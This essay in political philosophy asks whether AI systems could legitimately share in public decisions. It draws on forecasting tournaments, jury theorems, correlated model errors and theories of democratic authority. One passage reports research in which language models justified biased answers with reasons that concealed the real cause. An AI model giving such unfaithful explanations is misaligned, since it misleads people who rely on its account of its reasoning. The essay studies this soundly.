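Daniel Innerarity, a Spanish political philosopher, argued in 2023 that an AI takeover of democracy is epistemically impossible, because politics involves deciding under uncertainty and ambiguity. Greblo (2025), in *Intelligenza politica e intelligenza artificiale*, makes a similar case in detail. He thinks algorithms suit stable, well-defined situations such as chess, whereas in politics the facts are uncertain, the premises are vague, and people disagree about both what the problem is and how to solve it. Voters' passing emotions also make them hard to predict from past cases. He says AI could do better only if citizens became more predictable, which is unrealistic in a democracy.

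Greblo means this as a limit that further progress will not remove. He claims that machines would be unfit to make political decisions, not that nobody will ever hand such decisions to them.

Part of the argument is empirical. It is correct only if machines do badly at questions about elections, wars and new laws, where the past is a poor guide, and human beings do better at the same questions. If humans did no better, uncertainty would be no reason to prefer them.

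### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

Forecasting tournaments test this prediction directly. Metaculus (2026), which runs several, points out that nobody yet knows the answers to the questions, so an AI system cannot have learned them in training.

On 5 September 2026 a bot became the first AI system to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and that people came third and fourth. The questions included whether any American state or EU country would restrict the development of data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, reckons it took him less than 150 hours.

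The entrants who were closest to the truth for longest won the most points. Metaculus's usual measure, the peer score, compares each forecaster with the others. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster's score at any moment is

100 × ln(*p* / *g*)

where *p* is the probability she gave to what actually happened and *g* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that everyone else gave it. Suppose that the others all say 40% and she says 80%. She scores about 69 if the event happens and about −110 if it doesn't. Metaculus averages these scores over the life of the question, so forecasters gain by being right early and lose heavily by being confident and wrong.

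The Cup's entrants may not be the best human forecasters. Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professionals answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points a question in the summer of 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

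ForecastBench, another test, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One ranked slightly above them on questions drawn from prediction markets, which often concern novel, one-off events. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

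These results show that machines can forecast about as well as the best people over a few months, which is enough to refute the claim that humans can handle uncertainty but machines cannot. They don't show that machines forecast better. Greblo was writing about systems trained for particular tasks, whereas the new forecasting bots mostly use general-purpose language models that read the news.

His point about the past has some support, however. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the best AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, perhaps because starting from historical rates works badly in that field, but the best human forecasters have made the same mistake.

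Smith could reply that forecasting must be reckoning after all. A forecaster who works with an AI startup comes close to agreeing in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026). He thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than ours, but forecasting needs less judgment than he used to believe. People fall back on judgment when the full analysis would take too long, and a machine can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

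I doubt that forecasting is mere calculation, like adding up a bill. No rule determines how much a rumour about a new law should move a forecast, and some bots are much better at deciding this than others. A team of all 274 bots in Metaculus's summer contest trailed the professionals by about 12 points a question, while the ten best bots nearly matched them.

### From forecasts to choices

Governments have begun to buy these forecasts. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions that one startup, Mantic, has worked for the British government. But a town deciding about a dam needs more than accurate predictions.

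A council deciding whether to build a dam needs to know what would happen if it built the dam and what would happen if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Towns with dams may flood more often than towns without them because flood-prone towns are the ones that build dams. The council wants to know what the dam would cause, but answers to that question are hard to score because nobody sees the same town both with and without its dam. The institute's researchers are studying the problem with a computer strategy game, since they can reload a saved game and change one thing.

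The Cup also covers about four months, and a dam might stand for a century.

If machines became excellent at all of this, the council would know how many floods the dam would prevent and what would happen to the four families. It would still have to decide whether drier cellars are worth four farms. Greblo's argument is much stronger here. Somebody has to make a tournament question precise enough for everyone to agree later on the answer, and in politics people fight over that step. One resident thinks the town's problem is the river, and another thinks it is that the council keeps letting people build next to the river.

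Success at forecasting is very weak evidence that a machine can judge which ends are worth pursuing. A machine can argue about ends, and may do it well, but no later event will show that it was right. People have no record of results that proves them good at choosing ends either, so their claim to choose has to rest on something else, such as having to live with the result.

### Responding to reasons

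On a functional account of judgment, something judges if its conclusions respond to reasons, whatever it is made of. Suppose a machine supports building a dam. Its support should weaken if the river records are changed so that the worst floods are half as high, but not if only the farmers' surnames are changed. It should also be able to take account of an objection that nobody prepared it for, such as a geologist writing to say that the valley floor leaks.

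A thermostat responds to temperature, but few people would say that it judges. A functionalist can answer that the thermostat responds to one consideration in one way and has nothing to weigh against it. A thermostat differs greatly from a judge, even though no sharp line separates them.

AI systems can at least produce reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Its answer was 7%, on the grounds that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that people might not bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness, and that nobody measures colds well enough to confirm the fall.

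Those reasons are sensible, but they may not have produced the number. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often and justified it with arguments that did not mention the pattern. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, and none gave its position as a reason.

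Neither people nor machines can be trusted to report why they reached a conclusion. A more informative test is to change one fact at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. This is easier with a machine, because its owner can erase its memory and ask again, while a judge would remember the case.

The classic objection to accounts of this kind is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for answering Chinese notes with other Chinese characters. Readers outside think he writes Chinese well, but he doesn't understand any of it. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He may be right, but the objection matters less for some purposes. If the notes were about the dam, and the answers changed whenever the evidence did, the town could rely on them even if no one in the room understood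 them. If weighing considerations is enough for judgment, I think the best current systems probably make judgments about some matters of fact. Whether they understand what they are judging is a separate question that can't be settled by looking at their forecasts.

### Two identical rulings

One of the four farmers goes to court because he thinks the council has offered too little for his land. A judge and a language model each read the file and, by coincidence, write the same ruling, word for word. It awards the farmer a sum, cites past cases and deals fairly with his best argument, which is that the council valued his fields just after a flood.

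The difference between the two rulings cannot lie in their text. An argument's quality does not depend on who wrote it, and an appeal court that found a mistake in one ruling would find the same mistake in the other.

The model's award and the judge's ruling might differ in how they came about. The Oxford legal philosopher John Tasioulas discusses this kind of difference in *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, using the example of Lex Machina, a system that can predict the outcome of American patent cases as accurately as a top patent lawyer. It relies on factors such as the amount of money involved and the names of the judge and the lawyers. Tasioulas compares it with an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by checking for snow in the picture. If the model reached its award in a similar way and then composed good reasons for it, the match with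 the judge's ruling is partly luck, and the model may not match a judge's ruling in the next farmer's case.

But a judge can also decide first and find reasons afterwards. Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, wrote in 1929 that he often waited for a hunch about the just result and then looked for the legal grounds. The farmer has reason to prefer a ruling based on the reasons stated in it, but that is not a reason to prefer a human's ruling to a machine's.

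Tasioulas also argues that a merciful sentence from a machine would convey a different message from the same sentence passed by a judge, because only the judge can feel for the defendant. This seems right about mercy. A defendant may want someone to have understood what he went through, just as a widow would rather have a letter from a friend than the same words from her insurance company. But being understood matters much less in a dispute over the price of a field.

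A third copy of the ruling could come from a law student who wrote it as an exercise. She is human, she weighed the arguments, and she cared about getting it right, so she meets even Smith's standard, but her ruling binds nobody. The judge's ruling binds the council because the judge holds an office. Even if the judge had reasoned badly, her ruling would have bound the council until someone appealed.

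The model is in the student's position unless someone with the right to do so appoints it as a judge. Tasioulas would object to the appointment, partly because nobody could hold the model personally accountable for its rulings. His objection would be just as strong if the model's rulings were judgments in every sense.

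## The case for admission from better decisions

A town might appoint the model as a judge because it gets more cases right than the people on the bench. The general argument for admitting non-human judgment to public decisions goes like this:

1. Some public decisions are better than others, and what makes them better does not depend on who made them or how.
2. A non-human judge may find the better decision more reliably than the people who decide now, or may help them find it.
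3. Governments have a strong reason to decide well, since their mistakes can cost people their homes or their lives.
4. So governments have a reason to include that judge.

Other reasons could outweigh this conclusion, and it leaves open whether the judge should advise, vote or rule alone. To show that a machine's ruling would be legitimate, a defender also has to argue that deciding well can give something the right to decide.

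### How well people judge

Defenders of admission often begin with human failings. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that eight Israeli judges granted about 65% of parole requests just after a meal break, and that the share fell steadily until the next break. People often cite this as proof that hungry judges are harsh, but the order of cases may explain some of the pattern. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before each break.

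Comparisons between experts and formulas are better evidence. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared the two at predicting people's health and behaviour. The formulas were more accurate in about half the studies and about as accurate in nearly all the rest. Philip Tetlock, who collected political experts' forecasts for about two decades, found no field in which the experts clearly beat even crude extrapolation from past trends. Like the forecasting tournaments, though, these studies test predictions, not choices between goals.

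If a machine did decide better, officials might have a duty to use it. Someone who decides for other people owes them more than effort. A doctor who works hard with an obsolete test still fails her patient if a better test was available. But this duty depends on proof that the machine is better, including proof that it does not treat some groups unfairly. Officials could also fulfil the duty by consulting the machine, which would give it only an evidence role.

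In *Against Democracy* (2016), the political philosopher Jason Brennan proposes a "competence principle", which holds that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. A defendant whose jury ignored the evidence has a complaint even if the verdict happened to be right. Brennan thinks voters often act like that jury, and he wants governments to experiment with epistocracy, in which political power depends partly on knowledge.

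One of his proposals is "government by simulated oracle". Citizens would say what they want and take a test of basic political knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate what the same public would have wanted if everyone had got full marks. There may be no human who holds the resulting opinion, so an epistocrat who supports this proposal already accepts something close to a non-human judgment.

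### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematics behind the argument for better decisions dates from 1785, when Condorcet published his jury theorem. The theorem concerns voters who choose between a correct option and an incorrect one. It assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that the voters are independent, meaning that one voter being right doesn't change the chance that another is. The original form also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

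Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time. All three are right in 21.6% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and exactly two are right in 43.2% (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4), so the majority is right in 64.8%. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 such voters it is right about 99.9% of the time. This is one way to make precise Aristotle's idea that the many can judge better than a few experts. But if voters are wrong more often than they are right, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. With 101 voters who are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

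None of these assumptions requires voters to be human. A voter is anything that picks one of the options and has some chance of picking correctly. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) remarked in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* that one could apply results like this to artificial intelligence by relabeling the variables. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) apply the theorem to AI in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, and point out that their own result covers jurors, sensors and AI models.

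The theorem does not require judgment either. A barometer that was right about tomorrow's rain 55% of the time would count as a voter. So the theorem can show that a machine's answers are worth having, but not that the machine ought to have a vote.

### Eleven votes for one machine

When some voters are more accurate than others, equal votes waste information. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the political scientist Bernard Grofman set out the best alternative. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show that if voters are independent and the two options start out equally likely to be correct, a group is right most often when it gives a voter of accuracy *p* a weight proportional to

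ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The weights follow from how evidence changes odds. Suppose the odds are even that the town should build its dam. A vote to build from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies those odds by nine, because she is nine times as likely to vote that way if building is correct as if it is not. A vote from someone who is right 55% of the time multiplies them by only about 1.22 (55/45). Each voter's weight is the logarithm of her multiplier, so the group can add up the weights on each side instead of multiplying odds. A voter who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

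Shapley and Grofman describe a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best members alone. Weighting the votes optimally raises this to 92.7%. Under these weights, the two best members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three breaks the tie when they don't.

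Suppose that an AI system is right 90% of the time and joins 101 residents who are each right 55% of the time. Its weight is about 2.20 and each resident's is about 0.20, so it should have about as much weight as 11 residents. When the system is right, the group decides correctly if at least 46 residents agree with it, which happens about 98% of the time. When the system is wrong, the group decides correctly if at least 56 residents disagree with it, which happens about half the time. The group is therefore right about 93% of the time.

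| Who decides | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 101 residents, one vote each | 84% |
| 100 residents and the system, one vote each | 86% |
| The system alone | 90% |
| 101 residents and the system, with optimal weights | 93% |

Giving the system one ordinary vote adds only about two points. Most of the improvement comes from giving it more say than a person, so this is an argument for epistocracy. The result is more extreme in small groups. If the system joined a council of ten people who were each right 55% of the time, the best rule would be to follow the system even when all ten disagreed with it.

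Advice alone might not give the town the full benefit. A resident who knows she is right 55% of the time and the system 90% of the time should follow the system whenever they disagree. If everyone does this, the town is right 90% of the time and loses the three percentage points that the residents' own judgments added. The residents could avoid this by recording their votes before they hear the system's answer.

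### A thousand copies

If 1,000 independent systems were each right 90% of the time, their majority would practically never be wrong. But copies of one AI system tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent voters *n* correlated ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones. With a correlation of 0.8, 1,000 copies are equivalent to 1,000 / 800.2, or about 1.25, independent voters. More copies would hardly help, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that even with a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to only about ten independent voters.

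This number measures how much the committee's share of correct votes varies from question to question. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that it does not determine how often the majority is right, which depends on how the errors come to be correlated. Suppose that on 80% of questions all 1,000 copies give the same answer, which is right 90% of the time, and that on the rest they answer independently. The correlation is then 0.8, and the majority is right about 92% of the time, two percentage points more than a single copy.

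If the town gave each copy an ordinary vote, the copies would outvote the 101 residents whenever they all agreed. The town would be right about 92% of the time, slightly less often than with one copy whose vote had a weight of 11. Accuracy is therefore no reason to count every copy as a voter, though fairness to the copies might be.

More independent evidence would improve a committee's decisions, but adding members may not provide it. *Odds Law* proves that as a committee with shared blind spots grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes a similar point about people. Voters may all believe the same lying witness even when secret ballots stop them from copying each other.

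The 101 residents are therefore probably not independent either. If they read the same local newspaper and their errors have a correlation of 0.05, they are equivalent to about 17 independent voters. Seventeen independent voters who are each right 55% of the time produce a correct majority about 66% of the time, rather than 84%. This estimate is rough, but it shows that defenders of voting can't rely on Condorcet's figures any more than defenders of machines can.

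### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine large language models from seven companies tended to make mistakes on the same questions. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a majority of independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

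When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas models with independent errors would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. Using models from different companies barely helped, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli counted an answer as correct if most of 100 human annotators had given it, so some of the "shared errors" may be cases where the models agreed and the people were wrong. But the nine models were again worth about two votes on another test, which had fixed answers. Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators were worth between four and six votes. That comparison probably overstates people's advantage, because their own majority set the answers.

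Other measurements support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions closer to a court's work. A majority vote of the models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote often failed to select it.

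A town that consults several systems should therefore be suspicious if they rarely disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time would have at least two dissenters on about 61% of questions, even though their majority would almost always be right. Fewer splits than this could mean that the questions are easy or that the advisers share their mistakes.

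These results weaken the case for replacing a human electorate with a panel of machines. They count less against adding one machine to a group of people, if its mistakes differ from theirs. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would do better.

### Lechterman's algocrat

In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman asks what would follow if a machine were good enough to govern by itself. He imagines an "algocrat" that has read everything anyone has digitised, from Confucius to restaurant menus. It knows what citizens want but is not bound to give it to them. It decides which preferences matter and rules by its own judgment about justice and the common good.

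Instrumentalists hold that democracy is justified by its results. Lechterman argues that if engineers could solve problems such as bias, hacking and manipulation, a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged, as well as tempted, to hand power to the algocrat. This seems right, given how he describes the algocrat. But he avoids much of the difficulty by assuming that the algocrat is good at judging justice, without explaining how anyone would find that out.

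An instrumentalist might also want the algocrat to keep holding elections. In the earlier example, the system did better with 101 mediocre judges than alone. But this reason disappears as the system improves. If it were right 99% of the time, the same 101 residents would raise its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which would hardly justify the cost of the polling stations. Someone who thinks people should still vote in that case needs a reason other than accuracy.

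One possible objection appeals to equality, since giving some people more power than others can suggest that they are worth more. Lechterman doubts that this objection works against an algocrat, which would not live among us or expect privileges. He thinks a better objection may be that people would no longer see their society as their own work, though he is unsure how much weight this should have against a large reduction in injustice.

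### Whether there is a right answer

All these calculations assume that one option is correct before anybody votes. *Jury Theorems* calls this the theorems' central philosophical commitment. The assumption is easy to accept when the question is whether a dam would hold, but harder when it is whether the town ought to build one, because that answer also depends on values.

However, the assumption requires only a standard that the decision itself does not create, such as one a society has already made for itself. It does not require moral truths that hold for everyone everywhere. Suppose the town's charter forbids the council to take anyone's home if there is another way to stop the floods. There is then an answer to whether the dam would break the charter, and a machine could be better or worse at finding it. Often the difficulty is that people are answering different questions. One voter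 may ask which candidate would do most for the public good, and another which candidate would best satisfy the public's wishes.

Where nothing else makes a choice correct, Shapley and Grofman suggest defining the correct choice as the one that the majority of an infinitely large electorate would make. Voters can then be right or wrong, but the machine would decide well by predicting what people want, so its accuracy would be no reason to overrule them.

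Instrumentalists can reply that nearly everyone believes some political decisions are better than others. People who argue in a council meeting usually think they are right. Someone who believed that no decision was better than another could not complain that the machine had chosen badly. This is a good reply to general scepticism about right answers, but it does not show that every question has one. Where several answers are equally good, accuracy is no basis for deciding who should choose among them.

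### Who marks the exam

The optimal weights are useful only if we know how accurate each voter is. Shapley and Grofman anticipate this objection and answer that someone who predicts whether the price of gold will rise or fall the next day builds up a track record, and that where nobody has one, experts can rate each other.

Grofman and colleagues report Scott Feld's result that, if voters are independent, you can estimate each voter's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers, by counting how often that voter agrees with the majority. But if nine models share a mistake and a tenth avoids it, this method lowers the estimated accuracy of the only one that was right. Kohli tried a more sophisticated method that also works without the right answers, and in the main test it reduced the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%.

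Using one model to grade another creates a related problem. Kim and colleagues found that models overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also underrated more accurate models. A town that used one company's system to certify another's could make both errors.

A track record can also mislead. Someone who is usually right may still be usually wrong about a particular kind of case, such as a trial in which a witness lies convincingly. Suppose the town gives the system a weight of 11 because it was right about 90% of past questions, but it is right about only 55% of questions about dams. On dam questions, the weighted group would then be right about 76% of the time, which is worse than the 84% that the 101 residents would reach without the system. For a weight of 11 to improve these decisions, the system would have to be right on at least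 72% of dam questions.

The instrumentalist can answer that nobody measures the accuracy of councillors or voters before giving them power. The town could test a machine on thousands of cases, give its judgment a small weight at first, and increase that weight as its record grew. This is a reasonable plan for forecasts, but questions about what the town should value have no known correct answers to test the machine against. Being unable to tell whether it chose well would be a poor reason to let it take four farms, though some defenders might say that nobody could then tell that it did any harm either.

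### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund accepts more of the instrumentalist's argument than most of its critics do. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them than others. He answers an expert who claims a right to rule with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", because he denies that knowing more gives anyone that right.

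Estlund thinks nobody has authority over others unless the justification for that authority is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Epistocracy fails this test, because reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. If graduates had extra votes, for example, they might share an unnoticed bias that did more harm than their education did good. A resident could reasonably suspect this without being able to name the bias. She could suspect the same of a machine, and Kohli's results suggest that consulting eight others should not reassure her much.

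This objection would be weaker against a machine whose accuracy nobody could reasonably doubt. But the question of what makes it the boss would remain. Your reckless friend may agree that you invest better than he does and still refuse to let you manage his money.

Instrumentalists reply that politics is different, because the people of the town can't each decide separately what happens to the river. Whether the town builds the dam or not, some people will have to live with a choice that others made. Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to power over other people, and that a vote is a share of that power. A farmer whose neighbours outvote him can ask what makes *them* boss. They might say that voting is fair, but Estlund himself points out that tossing a coin is fair too. Estlund therefore requires a democratic procedure to be acceptable to all reasonable people and to do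 better than chance.

This reply shows that human voting needs a justification too, and that results are probably part of it. It does not show that the most accurate judge has the right to rule. Joseph Raz bases authority on how well obedience would help people follow their own reasons, but even he makes an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a husband is an obvious example, though it is harder to say whether flooding the town's valley is another.

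## Whether people govern themselves when a machine decides

A woman who lets a matchmaker pick her husband may end up with a better one than she would have found, but she hasn't chosen him. Some critics of machine rule make a similar complaint about politics. However good the machine's decisions were, the people living under them would no longer govern themselves. Their argument is short:

1. A law or ruling is legitimate only if the people it binds can see themselves as its authors.
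2. People are not the authors of what a machine decides.
3. So what a machine decides is not legitimate.

An author can be someone who makes a decision or, in Hobbes's sense, someone who authorises an agent to make it. People don't author a machine's rulings in the first sense, but they might in the second. Most of the dispute is about which kind of authorship self-government needs.

### Rousseau's stewards

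Rousseau thought that a people had to make its own laws. He argued that nobody could represent a people's sovereignty, because it consists in their general will, and a will is either your own or someone else's. On his view, deputies are only the people's stewards and cannot make final decisions, and a law that the people have not ratified in person is void. He wrote that the English were free "only during the election of members of parliament", though they thought of themselves as a free people.

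On this view, neither a machine nor a parliament has the right to make a town's laws. But Rousseau allows representatives to carry out the laws. He also thinks that laws concern citizens in general, and that decisions about particular people or things belong to the government. Flooding four farms looks like a decision of that kind. Rousseau's townspeople would therefore have to vote on the general rules about floods and compensation, but they could leave this one dam to officials, and perhaps to a machine. This is surprising, since the farmers may care much more about the dam than about the rules.

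The doctrine is also very demanding. Rousseau doubts that a people can keep its sovereignty unless its city is very small, and he says the Greeks could assemble constantly partly because slaves did their work. Machines might one day give people that much free time without slavery, but this would be a reason to let machines do people's work, not to let them vote in people's place. Anyone who accepts parliaments but objects to machines needs a different argument from Rousseau's.

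Rousseau does leave people one way to make rules their own when they did not write them. In a chapter that *Unity and Faction in the Republican Tradition* reprints, he says that rulers' commands can pass for the general will as long as the people are free to oppose them and don't. Similarly, old laws bind because the people could have repealed them. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement that the people ratify laws in person, unless silence counts only when it comes from people who meet regularly and know which laws they are leaving in place. If so, residents could make a machine's rule their own by keeping it, provided they knew about it and could easily have struck it down.

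### Habermas on authors and addressees

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1999), an essay about his book of the same name, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas keeps the idea of authorship without requiring everyone to attend an assembly. He says people are free under the law only if, when they use their political rights, they can understand themselves as authors of the norms they have to obey. A norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. That discussion must be public and open to all, and participants must be sincere, have equal rights to speak, and face no pressure to change their minds except that of the better argument.

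This test asks what people *could* agree to, but Habermas thinks legitimacy comes from discussions and votes that actually happen. So on his view a machine couldn't apply the test alone by simulating the discussion and announcing the result, much as Kant's lawmaker imagines what a whole people could accept. One of his reasons is that lawmakers can't know which cases are alike until the people concerned have spoken. Suppose the town offers to pay each displaced farmer the value of his land. One farmer owns his fields. Another would get nothing because he is a tenant, though his family has worked the same fields for a century. Among other things, they need to argue about whether the town should treat them alike. A machine could interview them both, and might ask better questions than a councillor would, but it would then be contributing to a real discussion rather than replacing it.

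Habermas also thinks "the people" is too concrete an idea for modern societies, and he locates popular sovereignty in free communication among citizens. Their arguments influence parliaments and courts, and officials carry out what those bodies decide. He admits real politics departs widely from this picture, but the picture explains how a citizen can be an author of a law she voted against, because she could argue about it before the vote and can still argue about it now.

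A machine's ruling might come close to this standard if the machine responded to what residents had said in public and they could reopen the question, but it would not if the machine read their messages privately and published only its decision.

### Slater's Landru

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed replacing elected legislatures with groups of citizens drawn by lot, each responsible for one subject, such as agriculture. Each group would have about 300 members serving three-year terms, with a third leaving each year. Guerrero thinks that rich interests would gain less from buying these members than from buying politicians, and that the laws would be better and closer to what the public wants. Critics reply that the rich could buy the experts who advise the groups.

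Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, assumes that Guerrero is right and asks where his argument would lead. He imagines Landru, an AI system that drafts policies using surveys and social media. Its policies are better than the politicians' own, so the politicians start adopting them. When one politician ignores Landru's advice and things go badly, outraged citizens vote in a referendum to hand all policy over to Landru. It can respond to public opinion between elections and give everyone's views equal weight, and it costs less than a parliament. Slater argues that if good government and responsiveness were all that mattered, we ought to prefer Landru to both elections and lotteries.

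Slater thinks it also matters that people authorise the important decisions about their lives. He compares a society under Landru to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer can fairly object, even if he would have ordered the same furniture himself. If he had told her to decide such things, she would not have wronged him. But Slater thinks the employer might still feel that something was missing, because he had not made the decision.

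According to Slater, autonomy is missing. He follows the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that an autonomous person decides what is valuable and is responsible for the shape of her own life. Slater assumes that the same idea applies to groups, and this is the weakest step in his argument. A town that votes to build a dam has governed itself, but the four farmers who voted against it have not shaped their own lives by losing. They might mind losing to a machine no more than losing the vote. The majority would have got its way without Landru, so it has a stronger complaint on grounds of autonomy than the farmers do.

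Landru's citizens authorised it once, but Slater answers that autonomy extends over a long period, so the public needs a regular say. The public must also know enough about the policies, and the reasons for them, to count as responsible for them. He would let a machine draft laws if the public ratified them and if some people could understand its reasons and explain them to everyone else. He points to Ireland, where a citizens' assembly prepared the question for a referendum on abortion. Under this arrangement, the machine would be one of Rousseau's stewards.

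### Electing a machine like a parliament

Slater also counts voting for representatives as authorisation, although voters rarely know what their representatives will do. Britons who elected a parliament in December 2019 did not know that the government would order the pubs to close three months later. If they authorised that order by voting, a town could perhaps authorise a machine to make decisions for four years without approving each one.

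Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue against letting AI systems make binding decisions. They are mainly concerned with systems that collect many people's opinions and write a statement of what the group thinks. One of their reasons is that legitimacy requires informed consent to the rules by which power changes hands. People can see how votes are counted, and know that everyone else can too, but they can't see in the same way how a language model weighed ten thousand comments or whether it gave each one equal weight.

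This is a good reason not to replace elections with a machine that reads people's wishes. It is a weaker objection to electing a machine, because the election could use ordinary ballots. Voters would not understand how the machine reached its rulings, but most of them don't understand how a finance ministry reaches its decisions either.

Revel and Pénigaud also deny that there is any definite collective will for a machine to discover. They give an example with seven voters and three options:

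| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If the option with the most first choices wins, A wins with four. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, B beats A nine points to eight. Both rules are reasonable, so a machine that announced the group wanted A would be making a choice between them that the group had not made. Revel and Pénigaud say people should use statements about what a group wants as a compass. Citizens can always tell a parliament that it has misread them, but a ruler who claims to embody the people's will perfectly can dismiss opponents as people who don't know what they want.

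Machines and elections both need a counting rule, so that need doesn't show that voting finds the collective will and machines miss it. But in an election, voters can choose the rule beforehand and check the result.

A machine's summary may have no author. Members of a citizens' assembly meet for weeks or months, come to see themselves as a group and take responsibility for what they propose. People whose comments go into a language model never form a group. Revel and Pénigaud think these people can still make the summary their own by endorsing it on reflection. That seems right, but it means the summary serves only as evidence until they do.

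Another of their worries applies directly to an elected machine. People normally authorise their equals on condition that they can change their minds. If everyone believed that a machine was far wiser than any human, nobody would feel qualified to overrule it, and the authorisation would become unconditional in practice. Landru's citizens were already outraged when one politician disagreed with it. The residents would still have the right to dismiss the machine, just as Locke's landowner could dismiss his steward without being good at accounts, but that right would protect them very little if they never dared to use it.

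### One task, one term or for ever

Whether appointing a machine is like electing a parliament depends on what people let it do and how they can take the power back.

The smallest grant of authority covers a single task, such as ruling on the dam. The residents would know what the question was, as the Athenians did when they asked Apollo to choose between the sealed jugs. But if they could still revoke the grant after hearing a ruling they disliked, the machine would only be advising them. For it to decide, they would have to commit to its ruling before hearing it.

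Taking back a machine's power does not undo what the machine has done. If it floods a valley, the residents can revoke its authority the next morning, but the farms will still be under water. A town therefore has good reason to ratify irreversible decisions itself, even if it lets a machine make the others.

A renewable term is closer to what a parliament gets. Rousseau proposed safeguards against governments that don't want to leave office. He wanted the people to assemble on fixed dates without being summoned, so that a government could not stop an assembly without openly breaking the law. His example was the decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans elected for one year and kept in office for a second, and who then tried to stay in power by forbidding assemblies. Each assembly should begin with two separate votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and one on whether to leave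 it in the same hands. A town could also vote separately on whether any machine should make its flood decisions and on whether its current machine should. Residents who disliked one company's system could then replace it without giving up on machines.

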